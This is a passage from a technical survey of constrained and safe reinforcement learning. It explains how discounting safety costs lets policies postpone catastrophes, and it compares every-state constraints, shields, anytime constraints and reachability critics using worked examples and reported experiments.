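Their method first calculates an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from each state. The agent starts with a risk allowance equal to the overall limit. At each step, it chooses an action and sets an allowance for each possible next state. The average of the new allowances can't exceed the old one, and no allowance may be lower than the bound for that state. Suppose the allowance is 1% and an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. The agent could set the allowance to 1.6% in the first state and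 0.4% in the second if it expects taking risks to bring more reward in the first.

In a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and more than 100,000 states, the agent had to survive 1,000-step episodes with at least 99% probability. It stayed within the limit throughout training, as in the other tasks. CPO and a method with a Lagrange multiplier also seemed to learn the constraints but failed to earn good rewards. The Pac-Man result is better evidence about late harm than the tank result, because a collision at the end of an episode would add almost nothing to a cost discounted at $\gamma = 0.99$. But shielding requires knowing in advance how actions affect safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by allowing a range of possible transition probabilities, which the agent can estimate from samples.

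A shield that observes only the actions an agent takes has a more basic limitation. Heck and colleagues prove that no such shield can guarantee a limit on the probability of failure without interfering with some safe policies. Suppose that a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, that each room has a button that causes a catastrophe, and that the limit is 50%. An agent that would press the button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would press it in either room is certain to cause the catastrophe. The shield observes what the agent does in one room but not what it would have done in the other, so it has to block some safe agents or allow some unsafe ones.

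### Extinction of a species

Extinction is a clear example of a harm that happens once and can't be reversed. In *Efficient Exploration for Constrained MDPs*, Alkaee Taleghan and Dietterich (2018) consider managers who want to spend as little as possible on controlling an invasive plant while keeping the probability that a native species dies out below a threshold. Alkaee Taleghan and Dietterich prefer this constraint to a large penalty for extinction because a penalty doesn't specify how likely extinction is. They also found constrained problems easier to explain to stakeholders. Stakeholders disliked policies that choose actions at random, so the algorithm searches only for deterministic policies.

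The test case is a river with three segments and tamarisk, an invasive plant, already growing in one place. Extinction means no native plants are left anywhere along the river. Simulators for such problems can be slow, so the goal was to find a good policy with few simulated steps. The new algorithm usually needed fewer steps than its competitors, especially under strict limits. An improved version of Geibel and Wysotzki's method often used all 3 million samples without reaching the required accuracy.

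Although the threshold is supposed to limit a probability, the river experiments used a discount factor of 0.95 per step for the risk. If a step were a year, an extinction 50 years away would count for less than 8% of one happening now. The formula also adds up the probability of being in a catastrophic state at every step. Since these states are permanent in the model, the total is the probability of extinction only if the discount factor is 1 and the sum stops when the species dies out.

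Alkaee Taleghan and Dietterich compared discounted and undiscounted risk on a small grid with a goal and two catastrophic squares. The policy that minimised discounted risk moved towards the goal more slowly than the one that minimised undiscounted risk. Reaching the goal sooner would have ended the danger sooner, but discounting favours delay because it gives later catastrophes less weight.

### Averages, chances and running totals

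So far the limit has applied to an expected total. Some costs come with a budget, such as the fuel in a tank, and a designer can then require different things of the total. An expected-cost constraint keeps the average total within the budget. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total exceeds it. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter requirement, the anytime constraint, under which the running total must never exceed the budget $B$ at any step of any run that can occur:

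$$P\bigl(c_0 + \cdots + c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } t \le H\bigr) = 1.$$

One of their examples is a car that must not run out of fuel. Burning fuel has a positive cost, refuelling has a negative one, and the budget is the tank's capacity. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the car can take one of three roads.

| Road | Expected total | Chance that the final total exceeds 50 | Chance of running dry on the way |
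|---|---|---|---|
| City: needs 20 litres, or 70 in heavy traffic, with equal odds | 45 | 50% | 50% |
| Valley: needs 40 litres, or 60 if there is a detour (1% of trips) | 40.2 | 1% | 1% |
| Mountain: needs 60 litres to reach a station that supplies 30 | 30 | 0% | 100% |

All three roads satisfy a limit of 50 litres on the expected total. If the designer allows a 1% chance that the final total exceeds 50, only the valley and mountain roads pass. None of them satisfies the anytime constraint. The mountain road has the lowest expected total, but it always leaves the car stranded because the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the station where the driver would buy more.

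McMahan and Zhu show that the best policy under an expected-cost or chance constraint can violate an anytime constraint arbitrarily badly. Reducing the budget until the policy is safe can sacrifice an arbitrarily large amount of reward. The agent has to remember how much of the budget it has used, since the best turn at a junction depends on whether there are 5 litres left or 30. Their algorithm adds the running total to the state and removes every action that might take the total over the budget. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then solve the problem.

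The extra memory makes the problem harder to compute. Even with a single anytime constraint, it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. With two budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies both is hard in the same sense. McMahan and Zhu allow the total to go slightly over the budget, which makes an efficient solution possible if no single cost is too large.

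*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes limits on the total cost from limits on the cost at each step, which researchers have used for planetary exploration and healthcare. A limit of the second kind applies to each step's cost separately, so a factory allowed to release 2 grams of a poison a day can release 1 gram a day forever, however much builds up in the reservoir.

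These differences largely disappear for a one-off catastrophe. The total is either 0 or 1, so the expected total and the chance of exceeding a budget of 0 both equal $P(T \le H)$. An anytime constraint requires this probability to be zero, so the remaining choice is whether to allow any risk.

One formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues requires a run's discounted total to stay within a threshold with probability 1. Discounting can undermine even this requirement. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a threshold of 0.01, the early-risk policy fails because 1% of its runs have a total of 0.90, and the steady-risk policy fails because about 4.5% of its runs end in catastrophe before step 459. The late-catastrophe policy, which always bursts the vessel, is the only one that passes, because each of its runs has a total of 0.000043.

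## Checking the constraint once or in every state, with one discount factor or two

A standard CMDP applies all of these limits to the expected cost from the starting state only, so a policy can meet the constraint at step 0 and still lead to states from which it would fail. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the late-catastrophe policy passes at step 0, although the explosion has a weight of 0.37 when discounted to step 900. An every-state constraint applies the limit again from each state the agent reaches.

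The distinction would hardly matter without constraints. Bellman's principle, the basis of most reinforcement learning, holds that a policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it can reach, but this may not hold when the policy must satisfy a constraint.

### Haviv's example

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy of a constrained problem may violate Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce Haviv's example. A system starts in state x. It then moves with equal probability to a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, or to state y, where the agent makes its only decision. Action b leads to a region that pays \$20 a step, with 10% of the time in bad states. Action a leads to a safer region that pays \$10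 a step. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%.

An agent that starts at x is not allowed to plan to choose b at y, because the expected share would be $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$. An agent that starts at y could choose b, since 10% is within the limit. Haviv thought b was the sensible choice at y in either case. By then the system has escaped the first region, so it seems odd that the danger there still restricts the agent.

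Chong and colleagues partly restore Bellman's principle. They prove, under standard optimality conditions, that the original policy remains optimal at y if the limit there is adjusted for the other branches. The first region uses so much of the allowance that only 5% is left at y, which rules out b.

The leftover limit can also be far too loose. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average. If they don't win the lottery, buying a yacht would leave them broke 40% of the time, so they save instead and are broke only 20% of the time. All the slack then goes to the unlikely case of a win. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, the person could squander everything after a win and be broke forever, and the average would still be only 20.8%. Similarly, if a sensor in a plant breaks in 0.5% of runs, a controller could burst the vessel in every one of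 those runs and still meet a limit of 0.01, even without a discount.

Haviv recommended a limit that every run must meet with probability 1. A policy that meets such a limit from the start also meets it from every state it can reach. But in his example no policy can meet it, because half of all runs end up in the first region. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect, so that the first region doesn't count and the agent may choose b. This is reasonable for judging a decision at y, but less so for measuring how safe a plant is, because its neighbours are also exposed to the uncontrollable risk.

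Haviv's constraint concerns long-run averages, so the problem arises without discounting. Discounting adds a second problem, which appears even when nothing is random. If no cost has occurred by step $t$, a limit of $d$ at the start amounts to a limit of $d/\gamma^t$ from the state reached at step $t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 0.01 grows to 0.027 by step 100 and 0.20 by step 300. From step 459 onwards it exceeds 1, so the constraint allows an explosion that is certain to happen at the next step.

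### A discounted limit in every state

An every-state constraint keeps the limit at $d$ throughout. For a one-off cost, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\gamma^{T-t} \mid s_t\bigr] \le d$$

for every state $s_t$ that the agent can reach before the catastrophe. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.01$, the late-catastrophe policy now fails. Its cost is still 0.0099 at step 541, but at step 542, with 458 steps to go, it passes 0.01. The early-risk policy comes closest to the limit at step 9, just before its dangerous moment, with a cost of 0.0099, so it passes.

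The steady-risk policy also passes. Its future looks the same however long it has already run, so its cost is 0.0098 in every state before the catastrophe. Yet the chance that it fails within 10,000 steps is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or 63%. To find the highest constant hazard rate $p$ that the constraint allows, set the steady-risk policy's discounted cost to at most $d$ and solve for $p$:

$$\frac{p\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)} \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le \frac{d(1-\gamma)}{\gamma(1-d)}.$$

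With the same settings, the right-hand side is $1.02 \times 10^{-4}$, or one failure in 9,801 steps on average. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the right-hand side is about a tenth as large. An every-state constraint therefore works much like limiting the failure rate to roughly $d$ per $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 1% per 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Policies whose hazard rate varies are subject to a similar bound. From any one state, the chance of catastrophe within $m$ steps is at most $d\gamma^{-m}$, by the same argument as for a start-only constraint. That bound becomes useless for large $m$, but an every-state constraint lets the designer apply it afresh after every $m$ steps. Dividing $H$ steps into $H/m$ blocks and adding up the risks gives

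$$P(T \le H) \le \frac{H}{m}\, d\,\gamma^{-m}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, blocks of about 100 steps give the lowest bound on total risk. Each block has a risk of at most 2.7%, so the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 27%. A constraint checked only at the start doesn't guarantee any limit on the risk over that period.

A finer calculation improves on this considerably. Let $v_t$ be the discounted cost from the state at step $t$, or 0 if the catastrophe has already happened. Looking one step ahead,

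$$\mathbb{E}[v_t] = \gamma\,\bigl(P(T = t+1) + \mathbb{E}[v_{t+1}]\bigr).$$

Solving for $P(T = t+1)$ and adding up over $H$ steps makes most of the terms nearly cancel. Since no $v_t$ exceeds $d$, what remains is

$$P(T \le H) \le \frac{d}{\gamma}\,\bigl(1 + (H-1)(1-\gamma)\bigr),$$

or 11.1% over 1,000 steps. There is little room for a better bound, because a machine with the highest constant hazard rate allowed has a 9.7% chance of failing in that time.

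The bound also allows a looser threshold. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% over 1,000 steps, the designer can set $d$ to 0.0009 if the constraint applies in every state, but needs $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ if it applies only at the start. The early-risk policy still exceeds the looser threshold, but by a factor of 11 instead of about 21,000.

Unlike a start-only constraint, an every-state constraint can reject a policy just because the drone detects a danger in advance. Suppose the drone's 1% risk comes from a cracked rotor, which a sensor detects at step 5. One drone in a hundred then reaches a state in which a crash five steps later is certain, with a discounted cost of 0.95. The chance and the time of a crash are the same as before, but the policy now fails, and the designer could make it pass again by removing the sensor. If every policy has some chance of reaching such a state, no policy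 satisfies the constraint.

It also matters how an algorithm applies the limit. Suppose the controller can do something at step 100 that jams the relief valve and makes the explosion at step 1,000 inevitable. If the algorithm applies the constraint properly, it rejects any policy that does this, because the policy will violate the limit when it reaches step 542. An algorithm that only checks each action when the controller takes it would allow the jam, since at step 100 the action has a discounted cost of 0.00012. By step 542, when the cost exceeds the limit, no action can prevent the explosion.

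### An undiscounted limit in every state

Without a discount, jamming the valve has a risk of 1 from the start. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) insist on leaving risk undiscounted for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. They discount only the reward, and require the probability of ever reaching a failure state to stay within a threshold in every state. Among the actions that meet the threshold, the agent should choose the one with the most reward. If none do, it should choose the least unsafe one, so the drone with the cracked rotor still has a rule to follow. They also want deterministic policies, because these are easier to explain.

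They found that a straightforward algorithm for this problem may never settle on a policy. Their example is a corridor with a failure state at the left end, a goal at the right end and two squares in between. Every move reduces the total reward by one, so the agent does better when the episode ends quickly, even in failure. On the left square it can try to go left or right, and succeeds 70% of the time. On the right square it has no choice, and reaches the goal 30% of the time but otherwise returns to the left square. The risk of failure must not exceed 85%.

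If the agent always tries to go right, its risk from the left square is 59%. Going left once and then returning to this policy has a risk of 82%, which is within the limit, and it ends the episode sooner, so the algorithm switches to going left. But the new policy goes left every time, which raises the risk to 89%. The algorithm switches back to going right, and the cycle repeats forever. Both risk estimates are correct, but the algorithm uses the risk of going left once to justify a policy that goes left every time.

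Lee and colleagues' remedy, called recursive constraints, is to permanently forbid an action in a state once the algorithm has found it too risky there. In the corridor, this solves the problem after one cycle. In real learning, though, early risk estimates are often far off, so the algorithm would ban actions for no good reason. The full method therefore starts with the risk of failing at the next step, which doesn't depend on later decisions. It bans the actions whose risk exceeds the threshold, then looks two steps ahead with the remaining actions, then three, and so on up to $N$ steps. The estimates tend to overstate the risk.

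Lee and colleagues tested this on a grid with a cliff, where moves go in the chosen direction half the time and in a random direction otherwise. For a wide range of thresholds around 80%, the simple algorithm classified its policy as safe when it wasn't, and its estimates hadn't converged after 50 iterations. The new method had neither problem after 15 iterations. But it looked only 15 steps ahead. With the same setting, it would detect the jammed valve at step 985, far too late to do anything about it.

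Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki returned to the problem in a journal article, *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023). They define a different update and prove that it is stable, but it produces more cautious policies than recursive constraints do. They then relax it with adaptive hysteresis. (Hysteresis keeps a thermostat from constantly switching on and off.) The relaxed version is a heuristic, but it settles in the corridor example and produces less cautious policies than both other methods. It also works with function approximation, which larger problems require.

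### Separate discount factors for reward and cost

A designer who wants distant harm to count might keep a discount factor of 0.99 for the reward and use a higher one for the safety cost. Geibel and Wysotzki's undiscounted risk is the extreme case. Let $\gamma_r$ be the discount factor for the reward and $\gamma_c$ the one for the cost. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, step $t$ then contributes

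$$\gamma_r^t\, r_t - \lambda\,\gamma_c^t\, c_t = \gamma_r^t\,\Bigl(r_t - \lambda\Bigl(\frac{\gamma_c}{\gamma_r}\Bigr)^{t} c_t\Bigr).$$

The reward needed to offset a unit of harm at the same step is no longer constant. If $\gamma_c$ is larger than $\gamma_r$, it rises over time, so the agent does best to take its risks early. With $\gamma_c = 0.999$ and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, offsetting harm at step 1,000 takes about 8,500 times as much reward as offsetting the same harm at the start. If $\gamma_c$ is smaller than $\gamma_r$, the reward needed falls towards zero, so the agent does best to postpone its risks.

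Consider a delivery robot that can take a shortcut at every step. Each shortcut earns one unit of reward and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knocking someone over, after which the robot carries on. The limit on the discounted cost is 0.05.

| Reward discount | Cost discount | Best policy | People knocked over in 10,000 steps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.999 | Shortcuts for the first 51 steps, then almost none | 0.05 |
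| 0.99 | 0.99 | Timing makes no difference; for example, a coin toss at each step | 5 (with the coin toss) |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | Almost no shortcuts before step 69, then one at every step | 9.9 |

All three policies use up the same limit of 0.05. The last is the most worrying because, once the weight on harm has fallen far enough, the robot pursues reward as if there were no constraint and keeps doing so for as long as it runs. A designer who uses different discount factors should therefore make the one for cost higher than the one for reward.

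Even then, the best policy depends on the time as well as the state. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that with a single discount factor some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state, although it may have to randomise. With several discount factors, there may be no optimal stationary policy. Feinberg and Shwartz (1995), in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, prove that if some policy meets the constraints, there is an optimal one that becomes stationary and stops randomising after some step. Before that step, it may depend on the time and may randomise, but the number of constraints limits how many extra actions the randomising adds.

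The robot in the first row of the table follows this pattern. It takes the shortcut 51 times, takes it with 27% probability at the next step to use up the limit exactly, and never takes it again. This earns a discounted reward of 40. The best stationary policy takes the shortcut 5% of the time and earns 5. If the policy must be stationary and the robot also may not randomise, it can never take the shortcut and earns nothing.

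Despite this loss, Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs with Multiple Rewards*, restrict their search to stationary policies that don't randomise. This lets them turn a problem with several discount factors into a mixed integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They describe their algorithm as the first computationally feasible one for finding such policies.

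Shwartz's warning about weighted sums also applies here. Two discount factors generally model partial information, rather than a short time scale for the reward and a long one for safety. The random-lifetime reading of discounting helps explain why. Suppose the robot's delivery contract has a 1% chance of ending at each step and the danger to pedestrians has a 0.1% chance, for example because the street closes to the public. If the robot can observe neither event, its expected reward and cost are the same as with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999. At step 100, there is a 37% chance that shortcuts still earn anything and a 90% chance that they can still hurt someone. The robot becomes more cautious over time because elapsed time is its only evidence of whether either has ended. If it could see the contract end, it would stop taking shortcuts at that point.

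An agent that replans periodically can defeat the constraint altogether. In the first row of the table, the robot takes the shortcut in each of its first 51 steps because the clock starts at zero. If it replans every 50 steps, resetting the clock and the limit each time, it will take the shortcut at every step.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

The robot would not make this mistake if it tracked how much of its limit it had used. A common remedy is therefore to add the cost so far or the remaining budget to the state, as McMahan and Zhu do for anytime constraints and Yu and colleagues do for average costs.

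*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) combines the running total with a penalty. The agent receives its normal reward as long as the total stays within the limit. At the step where the total first exceeds the limit, the agent loses $\lambda$ times the whole total, and after that $\lambda$ times every further cost. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, penalizes cost even in runs that stay within the limit. The method also divides each penalty by $\gamma^t$, which cancels the reward's discount, so a late violation counts in full.

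They prove that a large enough $\lambda$ always produces a policy that meets the limit on expected cost. An earlier version, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), gives a similar result for a limit $\alpha$ on the probability that the total exceeds a budget $B$. It is enough that

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \overline{\Psi}}{\alpha B},$$

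where $\Psi^*$ is the highest reward possible without any constraint and $\overline{\Psi}$ is the highest reward possible if no run may exceed the budget. If these differ by 20, the budget is 2 and the permitted probability is 1%, a $\lambda$ of 1,000 will do. The formula assumes that some policy never exceeds the budget. The corresponding bound for expected cost becomes infinite if some policy can use up exactly the whole limit in every run.

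Neither result guarantees a good reward. In an example from the 2024 paper, an agent chooses among three routes and must choose each at least 10% of the time. Two routes earn 8 and cost 5, the third earns 3 and costs 3, and the limit on expected cost is 4. Jiang and colleagues' method finds a safe policy at $\lambda = 1.1$, while a Lagrange multiplier has to reach 2.6. Both resulting policies choose the third route 80% of the time and earn 4 on average. Choosing it half the time would meet the limit exactly and earn 5.5, but a fixed penalty doesn't make that mixture the unique optimum.

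Jiang and colleagues tested the running total and the penalty by adding them to two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SAC. On a grid with pits and a cost limit of 2, both versions met the limit after 1,000 episodes. A method based on Lyapunov functions earned more reward but incurred more than twice the permitted cost. The SAC version also did best on two Safety Gymnasium tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal, with a cost limit of 15. CPO earned about as much reward but exceeded the limit, while two other methods stayed within it and earned less. Each figure is an average over five training runs. The penalty matters as well as the running total, since on the grid a $\lambda$ of 0.001 gave almost the same results as no penalty.

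In these tasks, costs build up gradually, so the agent can learn something from the running total. Before a one-off catastrophe, the total is always 0. The agent learns nothing from it about the pressure in the vessel or the risks it has already taken, and still depends on an estimate of future cost. It needs to remember how much risk it may still take, as in the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which carries a risk allowance from state to state. That allowance must not be discounted either. If it were, the agent would divide it by $\gamma$ at every step, and an initial allowance of 0.01 would again exceed 1 by step 459. With an undiscounted allowance of 0.01, the agent could not jam the valve at step 100, because that would require an allowance of 1.

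## Why learning algorithms discount safety costs, and what happens when they do not

A limit on risk stops the controller from jamming the relief valve only if the algorithm has an accurate estimate of how risky the jam is. Most algorithms get this estimate from a safety critic, and the standard way of training one requires discounting future costs.

### The Bellman update

Take a fixed policy and a one-off cost. Let $v(s)$ be the critic's estimate of the discounted cost from state $s$, and let $i(s)$ be 1 in the failed state and 0 everywhere else. The Bellman update replaces each estimate with

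$$v(s) \leftarrow i(s) + (1-i(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(s')\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The algorithm doesn't have to wait for the end of a run, because its own estimate for the next state stands in for everything that follows. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

The discount makes repeated updates converge. Suppose two critics differ by at most $D$ in any state. After one update they are equal in the failed state, and elsewhere their difference is $\gamma$ times an average of the old differences, so it is at most $\gamma D$. After $n$ updates it is at most $\gamma^n D$. The update is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 updates reduce any initial error by a factor of at least 100.

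At the same discount factor, a start-only constraint with a threshold of 0.01 allows a catastrophe that is certain to happen 459 steps later. The two numbers agree because $\gamma^n$ multiplies the critic's estimate of the situation $n$ steps ahead, so it shrinks an error in that estimate and a real catastrophe by the same factor.

Without a discount, learning can fail even for a single safe state that always leads back to itself. With $\gamma = 1$, the equation for the state's value is $v = v$, which is true for every number. If the critic's estimate starts at 0.3, it stays at 0.3 however often the algorithm updates it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the equation becomes $v = 0.99v$, whose only solution is 0.

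Starting every estimate at zero, except in the failed state, avoids the problem in exact arithmetic. After $n$ undiscounted rounds, the estimate for the start is then $P(T \le n)$, which rises towards the true probability of ever failing. But the designer can't tell from the estimates when to stop. The estimate for the late-catastrophe policy stays at 0 for 999 rounds and jumps to 1 on the next. The estimate for the steady-risk policy is only 0.095 after 1,000 rounds, although it will eventually approach 1. Starting at zero works even less well with neural networks, because an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others. If such a shift raises the looping state's estimate to 0.3, no later update of that state will lower it.

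A discount also limits how far small errors can build up. If every update is off by at most $\epsilon$, the final estimate is off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.1, ten times a threshold of 0.01. Without a discount, the same errors can add up to 1 over 1,000 steps and can grow without limit in an endless run.

### Tracking the worst moment

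Control engineers often describe safety by a margin $\ell(s)$, which is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. For example, $\ell(s)$ could be the pressure in the vessel minus the highest pressure it can withstand. A policy is safe from state $s$ if $V(s)$, the largest value $\ell$ reaches from then on, is not positive. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, computes $V$, which satisfies $V(s) = \max\{\ell(s), V(s')\}$ if nothing is random, where $s'$ is the next state. The critic can learn from a margin before anything has failed, since a near miss also changes $V$.

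The looping state causes the same trouble here, because any $V$ at or above $\ell$ solves its equation. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, write as

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \max\bigl\{\ell(s),\, V(s')\bigr\}.$$

This is a contraction, and the looping state now has the single solution $V = \ell$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true worst margin, so researchers raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. A low $\gamma$ lets the early estimates settle quickly, and each later stage starts from the previous stage's estimates. Reducing an error by a factor of 100 takes 44 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ but 46,050 at 0.9999, and at exactly 1 convergence to a single solution is no longer guaranteed.

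At any $\gamma$ below 1, the critic can classify a doomed state as safe. Suppose the vessel's margin is −0.5 until it bursts and 1 from then on. With $n$ steps to go, the equation gives

$$V = -0.5 + 1.5\,\gamma^n.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is negative whenever the burst is 110 or more steps away. The controller could jam the valve at step 100, with 900 steps to go, and the critic would still classify the vessel as safe. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the critic makes the same mistake when the burst is 10,986 or more steps away.

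In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) changed the goal so that discounting errs towards caution instead. Their system must reach a target without failing on the way. They prove that, for any $\gamma$, the system can succeed from every state their discounted equation approves. As $\gamma$ rises, the set of approved states grows towards the full set from which the system can succeed. They point out that the safety-only equation has no such guarantee.

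The reason is easiest to see if we treat $\gamma$ as the chance that a run continues. A run that ends early without a failure counts as safe in the safety-only equation, but in the reach-avoid equation it counts as a failure unless the system has reached the target. If the target is a state in which operators have released the pressure, the bursting vessel never reaches it, so the reach-avoid equation rejects the vessel at every $\gamma$.

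The guarantee holds for exact solutions, which neural networks do not provide. The learned critics sometimes predicted success that the learned policy did not achieve. These false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game. Hsu and colleagues recommend checking the critic's predictions by simulating the learned policy from the current state before relying on them. This reduced the false-success rate to zero for the cars, as it must if the simulator is accurate.

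Hsu and colleagues also compared their method with an ordinary discounted sum of costs on a task in which a point has to pass two thin obstacles. The agents that used the sum hit the obstacles from the region just below them. However, the researchers used $\gamma = 0.95$ for the sum and 0.9999 for their own method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new goal from that of the milder discount.

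*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* also relies on safe arrival, but its guarantee doesn't depend on a critic. The designer first certifies a small region around an equilibrium where a linear controller can keep the system forever. A learned backup policy then has to bring the system into that region within a fixed time, and the main policy may choose only actions that keep this backup available. The algorithm checks this by simulating the backup from the current state. If jamming the valve would make the backup fail, the main policy may not jam it, however much later the explosion would come. The method kept a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state safe in every test. It requires a known, deterministic model, which many learning problems lack.

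### A yes-or-no critic

Designers who keep the discounted safety equation can demand a wider margin. For the vessel, requiring $V$ to be at most −0.4 instead of 0 moves the first mistake from 110 to 270 steps before the burst, but it also excludes every state whose present margin is above −0.4. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* that stricter thresholds restrict what the agent can explore and still don't guarantee that it can avoid failure forever.

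Their alternative drops the discount and allows only two values. The critic $b(s,a)$ is 1 if taking action $a$ in state $s$ makes failure unavoidable and 0 if the agent can still avoid failure. In a system without randomness it satisfies

$$b(s,a) = i(s) + (1-i(s))\,\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

This update is not a contraction, and it can have infinitely many solutions. Castellano and colleagues prove that all but one of them are useful. The exception sets $b = 1$ everywhere, so that every action in every state counts as unsafe. For any other solution, let $C$ be the set of states with at least one action of value 0. The theorem states that

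1. some policy can keep the system in $C$ forever without failing;
2. the system can't enter $C$ from outside;
3. any policy that avoids actions of value 1 while in $C$ keeps the system there.

The safety part follows from the equation. If an action has value 0, the present state isn't a failure and the next state also has an action of value 0. That action leads to another such state, and so on without end. Because the equation has no discount, a 0 means the same thing after a thousand steps as after one. With a discount, the value would shrink a little at each step, which is how a doomed state can end up looking safe.

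The remaining solutions can therefore be wrong only by labeling something safe as unsafe. For example, if there are two safe rooms with no door between them, one solution labels both rooms safe, two others label just one safe, and the spurious solution labels neither safe. To avoid the spurious solution, Castellano and colleagues give the algorithm some state-action pairs known to be safe. The agent then chooses at random among the actions it currently classifies as safe, and the algorithm retrains the critic on the resulting transitions until its labels agree with the equation on all the data.

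Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five possible torques and episodes of at most 200 steps. The known safe data came from a small grid around the upright position. Over five training runs, their agent failed less often than one that used Fisac and colleagues' discounted critic. After training, it was safe in nearly every test (they call the rate perfect in one place and almost perfect in another) and could still choose from a wide range of actions. The agent with the discounted critic was safe in every test only with strict thresholds, which left it fewer actions to choose from.

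This is a fairly weak test of discounting, because the comparison critic used $\gamma = 0.9999$, at which a failure 200 steps away keeps 98% of its weight. The gap probably has more to do with how the two critics learn than with the lower weight that discounting gives to distant failures. The theorem also requires the equation to hold in every state, but the algorithm checks it only on the transitions it has collected.

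A yes-or-no critic also cannot represent a small risk. In a random environment, one natural extension would assign 1 to any action that might eventually lead to failure, so the early-risk and steady-risk policies would both get a 1. The method suits designers who want a threshold of zero in an environment where zero is achievable.

### Looking many steps ahead

Chen and colleagues keep real-valued margins but try to separate convergence from accuracy. For each training target they draw a random number of steps $n$, with an average of $1/(1-\lambda)$, and take the worst margin that the system actually reached during those $n$ steps. With probability $\delta^n$ they also include the critic's estimate for the state at the end, and otherwise they ignore it. The contraction factor is the average of $\delta^n$, which is

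$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\delta}{1-\lambda\delta}.$$

With both parameters at 0.99, as in their main experiments, this is about 0.50, so each round halves the error instead of reducing it by 1%. They prove that the solution approaches the true worst margin as $\lambda$ approaches 1, even if $\delta$ stays fixed.

At $\lambda = 0.99$ the method still underweights distant harm. In the exact solution for the bursting vessel, the factor $\gamma^n$ in the formula for $V$ becomes $0.99^n(1 + 0.01n)$, which is 0.73 at 100 steps and 0.00047 at 1,000. Counting back from the burst, the critic first classifies the doomed vessel as safe at 228 steps, compared with 110 under the discounted equation. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.9999 gives an explosion 1,000 steps away a weight of 0.91 and makes convergence even faster. But the average lookahead is then 10,000 steps, and the algorithm needs recorded runs of that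 length. In the experiments, it looked at most 200 steps ahead.

The tests used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, first in simulation and then in physical form. After a disturbance, the critic should predict the fall or collision as early as possible. The table shows how long before a violation the critic first predicts it, as an average share of the longest possible warning. The last row shows a reference method that trains directly on the outcomes of completed runs.

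| Method | Simulated, flat ground | Simulated, thrown balls | Real, pushes | Real, thrown balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 99.98% | 99.4% | 80.9% | 73.6% |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.5% | 44.8% | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| λ = 0 (one-step updates) | 26.4% | 23.9% | 74.3% | 41.3% |
| Discounted equation | 22.1% | 22.6% | 62.1% | 13.5% |
| Trained on outcomes | 99.99% | 99.7% | 84.4% | 79.6% |

A critic that always predicted a violation would score 100% on this measure. The critic with $\lambda = 0.99$ was not doing this, since its estimates of the margin on flat ground had a mean squared error of 0.09, compared with 1.04 for the discounted critic.

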